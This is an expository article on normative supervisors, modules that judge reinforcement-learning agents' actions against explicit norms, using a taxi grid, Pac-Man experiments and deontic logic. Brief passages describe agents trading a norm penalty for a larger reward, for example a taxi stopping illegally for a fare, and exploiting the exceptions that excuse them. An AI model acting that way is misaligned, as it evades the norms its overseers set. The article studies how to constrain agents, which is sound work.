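# Normative supervisors: judging which norm an agent's action violates in context

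## What a normative supervisor is and what it works with

A normative supervisor is a software module, attached to an artificial agent, that judges the agent's actions against an explicit set of norms. The agent might be a driverless car, a care robot or a program that plays a computer game. It has a task and its own method of choosing actions, which is separate from the supervisor. The supervisor takes as input an observation of the agent's situation, including the action the agent has just taken or could take next, and a norm base, which is the set of norms in force with any priorities among them. It outputs a verdict of violated or not violated for each norm.

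Because the supervisor is separate from the agent, engineers can add or withdraw a norm without rebuilding the agent, and they can look up which norm led to a verdict. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) also use their supervisor as an event recorder. When a violation occurs, it stores the facts the agent had and the norms that applied. The norms may have legal, ethical or social origins, but the reasoning about them is the same.

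The following sections all use an example from Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. An autonomous taxi operates under a rule that forbids stopping on the road. Taxis are exempt because they need to let customers in and out, but the exemption doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. The same kind of stop can therefore break the rule on one street but not on another, depending on the context. Context here means the facts that determine whether a norm applies and whether an exception to it holds.

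### From weapons to taxis

The idea has a military origin. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, designed a component to keep an armed robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. They took the word "governor" from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. The governor sits between the program that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It turns sensor data into logical statements ("target is near a cultural landmark") and checks these against a list of prohibitions. It allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and some rule requires lethal force. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery and its controller proposed to fire. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery is a cultural landmark, and reported the constraint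 responsible. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that only the US Department of Defense could say whether such a system would be fielded, and that researchers get little feedback after they hand in a project.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) argued that the same need extends to eldercare, robot nannies and other service robots, and later designs have mostly been intended for civilian settings. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) followed the 2009 governor with the Jiminy architecture, proposed as a way to combine the norms of several parties, such as a family, a manufacturer and the legal system, in one smart home. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues in Vienna, connected a theorem prover to a program playing Pac-Man. *AJAR* (2023) used symbolic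 judges to train learning agents to distribute energy in a smart grid. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO (2026) draws on all three, using arguments from several stakeholders to reach a verdict that then trains the agent. None of this work provides evidence from real streets or homes. The Vienna supervisor has run in small computer games, and π-NoCCHIO has run in a taxi world on a ten-by-ten grid.

### Why a reward or a safety constraint falls short

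Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. Designers could therefore subtract points for bad behaviour instead of using a supervisor, but they would have to decide which actions to penalise and by how much. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reviewed attempts to do this and found little discussion of either choice. The designers had often set the values by hand.

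A reward may be good enough for a rule such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h". In Neufeld's counterexample, a car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if this is safe. Applying this rule also requires knowing that turning right counts as proceeding (otherwise there would be no need for an exception) and that, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The rule therefore involves one prohibition, one conditional permission and two definitions. To express all this as a reward, a designer has to work out whether each action complies in each situation, and then choose a number for it. This is hopeless by hand in a world with millions of situations. The numbers also don't show which rule they came from, so if the car later misbehaves, an engineer can't tell from its learned values which part of the rule went wrong. If the rule changes, the car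 has to learn again from the start.

Mixing penalties with rewards causes a further difficulty, which Alcaraz stresses. The agent can accept a penalty to get a larger reward. If an illegal stop loses the taxi 50 points and a fare earns it 100, the taxi makes the stop. Raising the penalty only helps until a larger reward is available.

A supervisor that trains an agent has to send it a numerical signal. A person can check how that signal was derived from stated norms and facts, and designers can keep it separate from the task reward. But the behaviour the agent learns from the signal can still be as opaque as any other learned behaviour.

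Safety constraints are a closer comparison. Engineers usually write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The formula G(¬danger), for instance, means that the agent is never in a state labelled "danger". Shielding, one of the well-established methods for making a learning agent respect such formulas, puts a filter around the agent that blocks actions likely to lead to a breach. This looks a lot like a supervisor, and Neufeld compares the two at length. But a formula of this kind treats a breach as something that must never happen. It contains no exceptions unless someone writes them in beforehand, and it doesn't specify what to do after a breach.

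Neufeld shows the second problem with a small game in which a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest. The merchant ought to stay out of dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it ought to negotiate with the bandits there by handing over its goods. The duty to negotiate is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which means it comes into force because another norm has already been violated. When Neufeld compiled both norms into one temporal formula, the merchant could not leave the area around its home, since going further would at some point have forced it into danger. Removing the first norm let it leave, but then its best route ran through both dangerous areas. Neither result matches what the two norms together require, which is to avoid danger where possible and negotiate where not.

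Exceptions are less of an obstacle, because Neufeld gives an algorithm that can turn some sets of norms with exceptions into temporal formulas. However, the algorithm needs a lot of computation, and its formulas describe permitted behaviour but don't include the norms that explain it.

### The agent and how it learns

The standard model of a learning agent's world is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

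- a set of states S, such as the taxi's position, its speed and the time of day;
- the actions A(s) available in each state s, such as stopping or driving at 50 km/h;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

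A supervisor also needs labels that connect raw states to its norms, because norms are about roads, taxis and parking, while the raw state may be a list of coordinates or a camera image. A labelled Markov decision process therefore adds a function L that attaches to every state the propositions true in it, such as on_road, in_city or is_taxi. The labels can come from simple tests (if the speed is above the limit, add "speeding") or, as Alcaraz suggests for images and text, from another AI system such as a classifier or a language model. Labelling deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because if the labels miss a parking lot, a supervisor that reasons correctly can still excuse a stop that violates a norm.

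The agent's policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, and earlier reward usually counts for more. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a fare worth 100 points two steps away counts as 81 now.

To find a good policy, many of these agents use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a), called a Q-value, of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It starts with poor estimates, tries things out (some of the time at random) and corrects one estimate after each step:

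Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent arrives in, the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take there, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the estimate based on the agent's latest experience and the previous estimate.

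Suppose the taxi values driving on at 40 points. It drives on, loses 1 point because its customer is waiting, and reaches a state where the best action has a Q-value of 60. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate for driving on is −1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53, which is 13 more than the old one. With α = 0.1, the taxi moves its old estimate a tenth of the way toward the new one and stores 40 + 0.1 × 13 = 41.3. After enough such corrections the estimates settle, and the policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The formula also doesn't refer to norms, so unless they enter through the reward or from outside, the taxi will stop wherever stopping has the highest Q-value.

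### Two kinds of norm

Regulative norms tell an agent what it must, must not or may do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with such notions, writes them with three operators: O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. Each operator can be defined through the others:

- F(p) is the same as O(¬p): forbidding the taxi to stop is obliging it not to stop.
- P(p) is the same as ¬O(¬p): the taxi may stop if it has no obligation not to.
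- O(p) is the same as ¬P(¬p): the taxi must stop if it has no permission to do otherwise.

Most real norms have conditions, which go after a vertical bar. F(stop | on_road) means "when on the road, stopping is forbidden". When the label on_road is true, the plain prohibition F(stop) follows. A norm without a condition, such as F(speeding), applies in every situation.

An agent can violate an obligation or a prohibition but not a permission, since someone who is permitted to enter a room and stays outside has broken no rule. Permissions can, however, make exceptions to other norms. If P(stop) means only that stopping is not prohibited, as in the definitions above, then a rule book that forbids stopping on the road but permits taxis to stop there contradicts itself. Logicians therefore distinguish weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which someone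 has stated explicitly and which holds despite a prohibition. The taxi's exception has to be a strong permission. To handle it, a supervisor needs a form of reasoning in which one norm can defeat another, so that a conclusion drawn from the general rule can be withdrawn when more facts come in.

The other kind, constitutive norms, define what counts as what. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing. The philosopher John Searle described such rules as producing institutional facts (a theft) from brute facts (a person, a door, an unpaid loaf). Constitutive norms can depend on context too. In Alcaraz's version, the shop rule does not apply if the person is the manager. The usual notation is C(A, B | Y), meaning that A counts as B in context Y.

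Constitutive norms don't require or prohibit anything on their own, but many regulative norms would never apply without them. In Neufeld's example of a hospital computer system, the norm base prohibits violating patient privacy, and the agent opens file X. The prohibition covers this action only if a constitutive norm says that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. Writing the rule in two steps also makes it easier to understand than a bare ban on opening file X, because it includes the reason for the ban.

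### A verdict on the taxi

Alcaraz's worked example uses all of these pieces. At 16:23 the taxi is standing on a city road, in service and without passengers, and a customer has asked it to stop. A parking lot within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. The norm base has two regulative norms, F(speeding) and F(stop | on_road).

The supervisor first turns the raw state into facts such as stop, on_road, in_city and is_taxi. It then applies the constitutive norms. Under one of them, a lot that close with that many free spaces counts as "parking spot near". The taxi is not moving, so it complies with the speed limit, and the verdict on F(speeding) is 0. But it has stopped on the road. Taxis are normally excused for this, but not when there is parking nearby, so the verdict on F(stop | on_road) is −1, a violation.

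Now take the moment of choice, with a customer waiting close by, parking near and a limit of 50 km/h. Alcaraz gives these illustrative values, where Q_R is the expected reward and Q_V the expected violations, counted as negative numbers:

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | +40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | +60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | +80 | −1 |

A taxi that considers only reward stops on the road. A supervisor can prevent this by blocking stopping and driving at 70 km/h before the taxi chooses. The taxi then takes the better of the two remaining actions, driving to the parking lot at 50 km/h. The supervisor can instead train the taxi by sending its verdicts during learning. The taxi builds up the Q_V column from experience, and afterwards it prefers actions with fewer expected violations before it considers reward. In this example, it again drives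 at 50 km/h.

The Vienna supervisor began as a blocking filter. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, turned it into a source of training signals, and Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added a way to count violations. Blocking works on an already trained agent, and changes to the norm base take effect at once. But the filter checks only the next step, so it can let the agent reach a state where every option violates a norm. An agent trained with the supervisor's signals can learn to avoid such states, but it needs more training whenever the norms change. After testing both approaches in simple games, Neufeld judged each effective but flawed and recommended using them together.

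## What it means for an action to violate a norm

A supervisor needs a definition of "violation" whether it blocks actions or trains the agent. Alcaraz builds one from four notions, which the supervisor checks against the facts it has derived from the current state:

- A norm is activated when its condition holds. F(stop | on_road) is activated whenever the taxi is on the road.
- Non-compliance means not doing what the norm asks. For a prohibition F(p), this means that p is among the facts. For an obligation O(p), it means that p is missing from them.
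- An activated norm is defeated when an exception to it holds, usually because an explicit permission covers the situation.
- A violation is non-compliance with a norm that is activated and not defeated.

For the taxi and the ban on stopping on the road, this gives:

| Situation | Activated? | Complies? | Defeated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi stands in a parking lot | no | – | – | 0 |
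| Taxi drives along a road without parking nearby | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Taxi stops on a road without parking nearby | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| Taxi stops on a road next to a half-empty lot | yes | no | no | −1 |

The verdict is 0 in the parking lot because the norm doesn't apply there. The moving taxi could stop without breaking the rule, but happens to comply. The taxi that stops where parking is prohibited does what the norm forbids, but has an excuse.

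Under this definition, a missing fact can create false violations of an obligation but hide violations of a prohibition. Suppose the norm base obliges the taxi to signal before turning, but the labels don't record the indicator. The fact "signalling" is then always missing, so the supervisor reports a violation at every turn. But if the labels don't record stopping, the taxi never counts as violating the ban on stopping.

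Most writers use "non-compliance" and "violation" to mean the same thing, and Alcaraz acknowledges departing from that usage. One practical benefit of separating the terms is that the supervisor can determine compliance directly from the facts and has to reason about exceptions only when the agent has not complied.

The other benefit of the notion of defeat is that it lets the log record when an agent relied on an exception. A designer could do without defeat by writing each exception into the norm's condition. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni do this in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they translate norms into temporal formulas. An obligation to do p, with a permission not to when q holds, becomes an obligation to do p when q does not hold. The verdicts are the same, but the taxi's excused stop on the road now looks exactly like a stop in a parking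 lot, so nobody can tell from the log how often the taxi relied on its exemption. That matters if an agent might be bringing about the conditions that excuse it, which a later section discusses.

### Does an exception remove the duty?

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that many duties are only prima facie, meaning that some feature of an act counts towards its being a duty but other features can outweigh it. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, give the example of someone who has promised to visit a friend for tea when their mother falls ill and needs her shopping done. If helping the mother matters more, the person ought to do that, all things considered, but the promise remains a reason to visit the friend.

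What should a supervisor report when the person goes shopping? Alcaraz describes two readings. On the prima facie reading, the ideal would have been to keep the promise, so missing the tea still counts as one violation, even if it was the right choice. On the other reading, which Alcaraz adopts, the mother's illness creates an exception. The promise no longer binds in this situation, and the count is zero. (Ross's view doesn't strictly require the first count. One can hold that a reason survives without calling it a breach to act against that reason.)

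The number of violations can differ a lot depending on the reading. In one of the Pac-Man experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, the norm base prohibited eating ghosts, but once Pac-Man had eaten one, it had permission to eat any others in the same game. Over 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts, and the supervisor counted 55 violations because the permission covered the other 42. On the prima facie reading, all 97 would count. In a stricter variant, where the permission covered only ghosts of the colour already eaten, Pac-Man ate 68 ghosts and the supervisor counted 57 violations.

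The choice also changes what an agent learns. If each exempt stop counts as a violation, a taxi that puts avoiding violations before reward will drive past its customer whenever driving on violates no norm, so the exemption has no practical effect. The exception reading is clearly the better fit for a permission that lawmakers granted on purpose.

It fits clashes between duties less well. Someone who misses the tea should probably phone the friend and, if the illness was foreseeable, should have planned the day to do both. An agent that receives no penalty for missing the tea has no reason to plan like that. A norm base could reasonably treat explicit permissions as exceptions but keep some penalty for failing to fulfill a duty when a stronger one overrides it.

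### Duties that begin with a violation

Contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the merchant's duty to negotiate once it has entered a dangerous area, are surprisingly hard to write down. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
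4. He doesn't go.

There is nothing contradictory in this. Standard deontic logic, which adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, nevertheless produces a contradiction. Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

In this logic, if A is obligatory and "if A then B" is obligatory, then B is obligatory too. So lines 1 and 2 give Ot, meaning that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬t by ordinary "if–then" reasoning, meaning that he ought not to tell them. But the logic has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the four lines contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a supervisor that reasoned this way could prove both that Jones violated every norm in its norm base and that he violated none.

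The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* covers the obvious repairs, using a version in which someone breaks a promise and ought to apologise. Dropping the axiom doesn't help much, because both Ot and O¬t still follow, and together they imply that every act is both obligatory and forbidden.

Rewriting lines 2 and 3 to have the same form fails in a different way, because one of the four sentences then adds no information, though in English each of them does. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, since an "if–then" statement of this kind is true whenever its first part is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to rob them" follows from the same fact. If line 3 instead becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, and so does O(¬g → anything).

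In the promise version, you ought to keep your promise, and since you didn't, you ought to apologise. Standard deontic logic also combines these into an odd duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

Prakken and Sergot trace the problem to standard deontic logic, which sorts situations only into ideal and non-ideal ones. Chisholm's third sentence ranks one non-ideal situation above another, since it implies that staying at home silently is better than staying at home after announcing a visit. Prakken and Sergot therefore start from an older family of logics, due to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, that ranks situations from better to worse. O(A) then means that A holds in the best situations overall, and O(A | B) means that A holds in the best situations where B is true. Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best situation overall, but he doesn't tell them in the best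 situation where he stays at home. Both duties can hold because they concern different sets of situations.

A supervisor also has to judge what Jones actually does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones required any solution to be consistent, to yield both what ought to happen ideally and what ought to happen now, and to be able to express that a violation has occurred. Alcaraz's definitions suggest a simple way to do much of this, which is to write the norms as O(g), O(t | g) and F(t | ¬g) and let only facts activate them. Jones is at home, so he violates O(g). O(t | g) isn't activated, so the clash never arises. F(t | ¬g) is activated, and the supervisor checks it separately. Jones commits one violation if he keeps quiet and two if he announces a visit he doesn't make.

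This rules out an inference that is useful for planning. Before Jones decides, the supervisor can't combine "he ought to go" with "if he goes, he ought to tell them" and conclude that he should phone them.

A general solution cannot rely on the duty to help lapsing once Jones has failed to go, with the duty not to announce replacing it. In a well-known puzzle by James Forrester, one ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently. A gentle killing satisfies the second norm and violates the first at the same moment, so there is no later time at which only the second applies.

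### The fence around the cottage

Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations can look alike in a rule book. Prakken and Sergot separate them with an imaginary set of regulations for holiday cottages:

1. Cottages must not have fences.
2. Any fence that does go up must be white.
3. Cottages by the sea may have fences.

Rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, so an owner with a fence by the sea has not violated rule 1 and owes no fine. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so an inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1 and has to pay any fine for that. If the inland fence is red, the owner has violated rules 1 and 2.

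Some earlier proposals kept such rules consistent by letting rule 2 block rule 1 whenever a fence existed. Prakken and Sergot object that the inland owner would then escape the fine. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) distinguish a duty that is cancelled by another obligation from one that is only overshadowed when someone violates it. Their companion paper, *DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995), ranks situations separately by how ideal and how normal they are. An inland cottage with a white fence is less than ideal, while a cottage by the sea is only unusual.

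*Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006), however, builds a logic on the intuition that a contrary-to-duty obligation is a special kind of exception. A supervisor could use this idea, but it would have to keep a record of the first violation, or it would miscount violations for every inland fence.

One case, a red fence by the sea, remains unclear. If any fence activates rule 2, the owner has violated it. If only a violation of rule 1 activates it, the owner has done nothing wrong. English regulations often leave open whether non-compliance or violation activates the second duty. Distinguishing the two is useful here as well, because it lets the author of the norm base specify which one does.

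Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in Pac-Man. To the ban on eating ghosts, they added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat one, it must do so while standing still. They then returned to a recorded position in which every available action violated the ban. Under the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would have broken both norms. It would still have logged the violation of the ban, as the cottage example requires. The test covered one position in one game, so it shows little more than that the mechanism works.

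### Which norm did the action violate?

A single action can violate several norms. In Alcaraz's taxi grid, driving fast across the pavement breaks both the ban on driving there and the speed limit. The supervisor judges each norm separately and, in the simplest version, adds up the verdicts, so this action scores −2.

Designers can also give norms different weights. If speeding weighs 1 and driving on the pavement weighs 5, six speeding violations are worse than one trip across the pavement. Alternatively, designers can send the agent a separate signal for each norm and rank the norms by importance. If the pavement norm ranks first, no amount of speeding outweighs a trip across the pavement. The right method depends on the norms, and the logic doesn't determine it.

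Adding up violations also makes the score depend on how someone happened to write the norm base. Suppose it contains a general ban on endangering people, a constitutive norm by which speeding counts as endangering people, and a separate ban on speeding. Speeding then violates both bans and scores −2. Driving at night without lights also endangers people, but if no specific norm covers it, it scores only −1, even though it isn't obviously half as bad.

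The supervisor should report both norms to an engineer who wants to know what went wrong. For the total, it would be more sensible to count the fast drive once, since the general ban already covers everything the specific one does. Prakken and Sergot make the related point that someone told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. But when the specific norm is a permission, as with fences by the sea, it conflicts with the general norm and works as an exception to it.

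Norms that are consistent on paper can still conflict in practice. For example, the taxi may be required to make way for ambulances and forbidden to drive on the pavement. If an ambulance comes up behind it in a narrow street, the taxi will violate one norm whatever it does. Alcaraz's supervisor reports the violation and leaves the choice to the learning agent, which tries to minimize expected violations. If both options involve one violation and lead to no others, the agent chooses based on reward, so the taxi may block the ambulance if that earns more reward. The norm base therefore needs a priority between the two norms. If the duty to make way creates an exception to the pavement ban, the taxi can mount the pavement without violating a norm.

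A supervisor can correctly identify a violation but attribute it to the wrong moment. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only for a while after swallowing a power pellet. Neufeld and colleagues examined violations of a ban on eating ghosts and found that the vast majority happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two edible ghosts and risked eating one whether it moved or stood still. The log records the violation at the last move, when Pac-Man had no better option. If Pac-Man made a mistake, it was earlier, when it swallowed the pellet or entered the corridor.

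### Judging acts or judging outcomes

A supervisor can judge an action by its likely or actual consequences. Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man supervisor judges moves in advance, and it counts a move as eating a forbidden ghost if the move could reasonably lead to eating one. It can therefore condemn a move that would have been harmless, because the ghost might have gone the other way.

The supervisor can also miss harm. In a version of Pac-Man where only blue ghosts were off limits, Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The game made the ghost edible after Pac-Man had moved but before it processed the collision, so Pac-Man ate the ghost. No norm prohibited the move when the supervisor approved it.

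Alcaraz's supervisor judges only outcomes, by checking whether the state the agent has reached violates a norm. This makes the stakeholder models much easier to write, because they don't have to include arguments about probabilities, such as "it was unlikely that anyone would get hurt".

The state has to include what the agent did, because otherwise, as Neufeld and colleagues show, checking it can give the wrong result. If a car must stop at a red light, a check of the state "at a red light" finds no stop and reports a violation before the car has had a chance to brake. If drinking while driving is forbidden, a check of the state "driving" finds no violation even when the driver takes a drink. They instead check the action together with the conditions before and after it.

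A more basic problem with judging outcomes is that it misses reckless actions that happen to cause no harm. Suppose a norm forbids hitting pedestrians, and a taxi passes a parked bus without slowing down. One time in ten, someone steps out from behind the bus and the taxi hits them. The other nine times, the supervisor's verdict is 0, although the driving was just as reckless.

Outcome judging seems able to teach an agent to avoid frequent risks that it can safely practise handling in a simulator, because the agent learns from many verdicts. After enough passes, its estimate Q_V for not slowing down approaches −0.1, while its estimate for slowing down stays at 0. An agent that puts avoiding violations before reward will then slow down every time, even though it was never judged reckless.

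An agent may not learn to avoid rare harms. If the chance of hitting someone is one in 10,000 and the agent passes the bus 1,000 times in training, there is about a 90% chance that it never hits anyone. Its estimate for not slowing down is then 0, the same as for slowing down, so it chooses the faster option because that earns more reward. Alcaraz's experiments don't test this, because violations in the taxi grid follow directly from the agent's own moves, as when driving fast always counts as speeding.

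Minimizing expected violations can lead to the wrong action even when the estimates are accurate. If all norms have equal weight, a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as 0.3 expected violations and an illegal stop counts as 1, so the taxi would risk hitting the pedestrian rather than stop illegally. Weighting or ranking the norms can correct this, provided the agent has seen enough accidents to estimate the risk.

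Averaging also doesn't help with a decision the agent faces only once, such as whether a taxi should drive through a flooded underpass, because the agent has no earlier attempts to learn from. If the taxi gets through, an investigator who later asks whether it should have tried will find a verdict of 0.

Human law deals with much of this by forbidding the risky conduct itself. A driver who speeds past a school commits an offence even if the street is empty. A norm base can do the same with, for example, a norm against passing a parked bus at more than 20 km/h and a label that records when this happens. An outcome-judging supervisor can then report a violation each time the agent does this, so the agent can learn without hitting anyone. However, someone has to identify the risk of passing a parked bus in advance.

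## Deriving the verdict by logical proof

The Vienna supervisor reaches its verdicts with a theorem prover, a program that works out which statements follow from given facts and rules. When Neufeld and colleagues built it in 2021, they needed a logic that allows exceptions but is simple enough for a computer to finish the proof before the agent's next move. They chose defeasible deontic logic, which one of them, Guido Governatori, had developed with other logicians.

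### How a rule can lose

"Defeasible" means open to defeat. A theory in this logic starts with facts, such as on_road, and has rules of three strengths for drawing conclusions from them:

- A strict rule (→) holds without exception.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) normally holds, but contrary evidence can block it.
- A defeater (⇝) proves nothing by itself. It can only block a defeasible rule for the opposite conclusion.

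Each arrow also carries a letter. C marks a constitutive rule, whose conclusion is a fact, and O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is an obligation. The ban on stopping on the road becomes on_road ⇒O ¬stop, and a strong permission becomes a defeater with the letter O. Finally, a superiority relation, written >, determines which of two conflicting rules overrides the other.

An obligation O(p) is provable if it meets two conditions:

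1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for O(p) is applicable, meaning that everything to the left of its arrow holds.
2. Every rule for the opposite, ¬p, fails. Either part of its left-hand side doesn't hold, or an applicable rule for p ranks above it.

A proof therefore resembles a short debate, with an argument, all the counterarguments and a reply to each. Only a strict or defeasible rule for p can override a defeater for ¬p. Another defeater can't, because defeaters express permissions, and a permission to stop doesn't contradict a permission not to stop.

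The taxi's exemption takes three rules:

- r1: on_road ⇒O ¬stop
- r2: is_taxi ⇝O stop
- r3: on_road, parking_near ⇒O ¬stop, with r3 > r2

If the facts are on_road and is_taxi, the prover checks whether stopping is forbidden by trying to derive O(¬stop). Rule r1 is applicable, so the first condition holds. But r2 is also applicable, and r3, the only rule that ranks above it, requires the fact parking_near. The second condition therefore fails, O(¬stop) is not provable, and the taxi may stop. If parking_near is added, r3 becomes applicable and beats r2, so stopping is forbidden again.

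If r1 were strict, the taxi's permission would have no effect and stopping would remain forbidden. A defeater would not be enough to oblige the taxi to stop, for instance when a police officer signals. That would require a defeasible rule, police_signal ⇒O stop, ranked above r1 and r3.

If the author forgets the ranking, each of the two duties blocks the other and neither is provable. This keeps the theory free of the contradictions that Chisholm's sentences produce in standard deontic logic, but it leaves the agent without the guidance the author meant to give. Proofs are also quick to compute, since the time they take grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, measured by the number of rules and of the statements in them.

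### From a game state to a list of moves

The Pac-Man maze has 20 by 11 cells and 97 food pellets worth 10 points each. Every move loses a point, clearing the maze earns 500 and getting caught by a ghost loses 500. Two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. A power pellet makes them temporarily "scared", and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues introduced a "vegan" version of the game in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, and the Vienna group used that rule as its first norm base.

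The supervisor sits between the part of the program that locates Pac-Man and the policy that picks a move. At every step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and which of the five actions (North, South, East, West, Stop) are available. None of these actions is "eat a ghost", so constitutive norms have to specify when a move counts as eating one.

Say Pac-Man is in cell (2,3) and a scared ghost is in cell (2,5), two cells to the north. A translator turns this into facts and adds the following rules:

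- pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C in_north_range
- ⇒O ¬eat
- scared, in_north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

The first rule holds because the cell north of Pac-Man is one step from the ghost, so the two could meet there. The second rule is the vegan norm, which has no condition. The third rule extends the ban on eating to the move that could amount to eating. The theorem prover, SPINdle, derives in_north_range, then O(¬eat), then O(¬North). The supervisor deletes North from the list and gives the remaining moves to the policy, which selects the one with the highest Q-value.

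The translator rewrites the constitutive rules whenever the facts change, because listing them in advance for every possible position made the prover slower. The theories rarely had more than 50 rules.

Pac-Man can take only one action at a time, so it could never satisfy an obligation to go north and an obligation to go east at once. A norm base that contains obligations to act needs extra rules stating that Pac-Man can't take two actions at the same time. The vegan norm base contains only a prohibition, so Neufeld and colleagues left these rules out.

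They also prove that the procedure returns either an empty list or a list of moves that violate no norm. This guarantee holds only relative to the facts and rules the prover receives. It doesn't cover the blue ghost that became edible mid-move, because the supervisor couldn't have learned of the change from the available facts.

When the list is empty, the supervisor saves a time-stamped report of every character's position and the available actions. An engineer can use the report to reconstruct the scene and, if necessary, add a norm that keeps the agent out of similar ones.

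### Choosing the lesser evil

An agent with no compliant action still has to do something. The supervisor then tests each available action by adding the assumption that this action is obligatory and running the prover again. SPINdle keeps a log of which rules applied, which lost to another rule and which had unmet conditions. From this the supervisor computes

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

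and passes on the action with the highest score. If several tie, the policy chooses among them. It does the same when two duties block each other and the prover returns no conclusion for either. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy, whose author Kumārila discussed conflicts between Vedic commands in the seventh century. His principle was to prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

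The contrary-to-duty test, where Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, uses this score. The new duty is the rule eat ⇒O Stop, and under further rules, an obligation to make a move within reach of a scared ghost implies eating it. In the recorded position, one scared ghost is directly to the east and the other is just around a corner to the northwest. Assuming East or West defeats two norms, while assuming Stop defeats only the vegan one.

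The score is crude because it treats all norms as equally serious and ignores probability. Walking onto a ghost's cell and standing next to the ghost each defeat one rule, even though in the second case the ghost may move away. This hardly matters in a game, but it would matter for an agent on a real street.

### What happened in the games

The agents learned by Q-learning before the supervisor's rules applied to them. One policy, "safe", came from a learner that couldn't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and so avoided both. The other, "hungry", came from a learner that could, and it hunted scared ghosts for points. The 2021 paper reports six tests of 100 games. In 2022 the group trained its agents for 250 games and played 1,000 games per test, with these results:

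| Norm base | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding danger | hungry | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
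| Vegan, cautious | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan, switch | hungry | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 / 0.043 |

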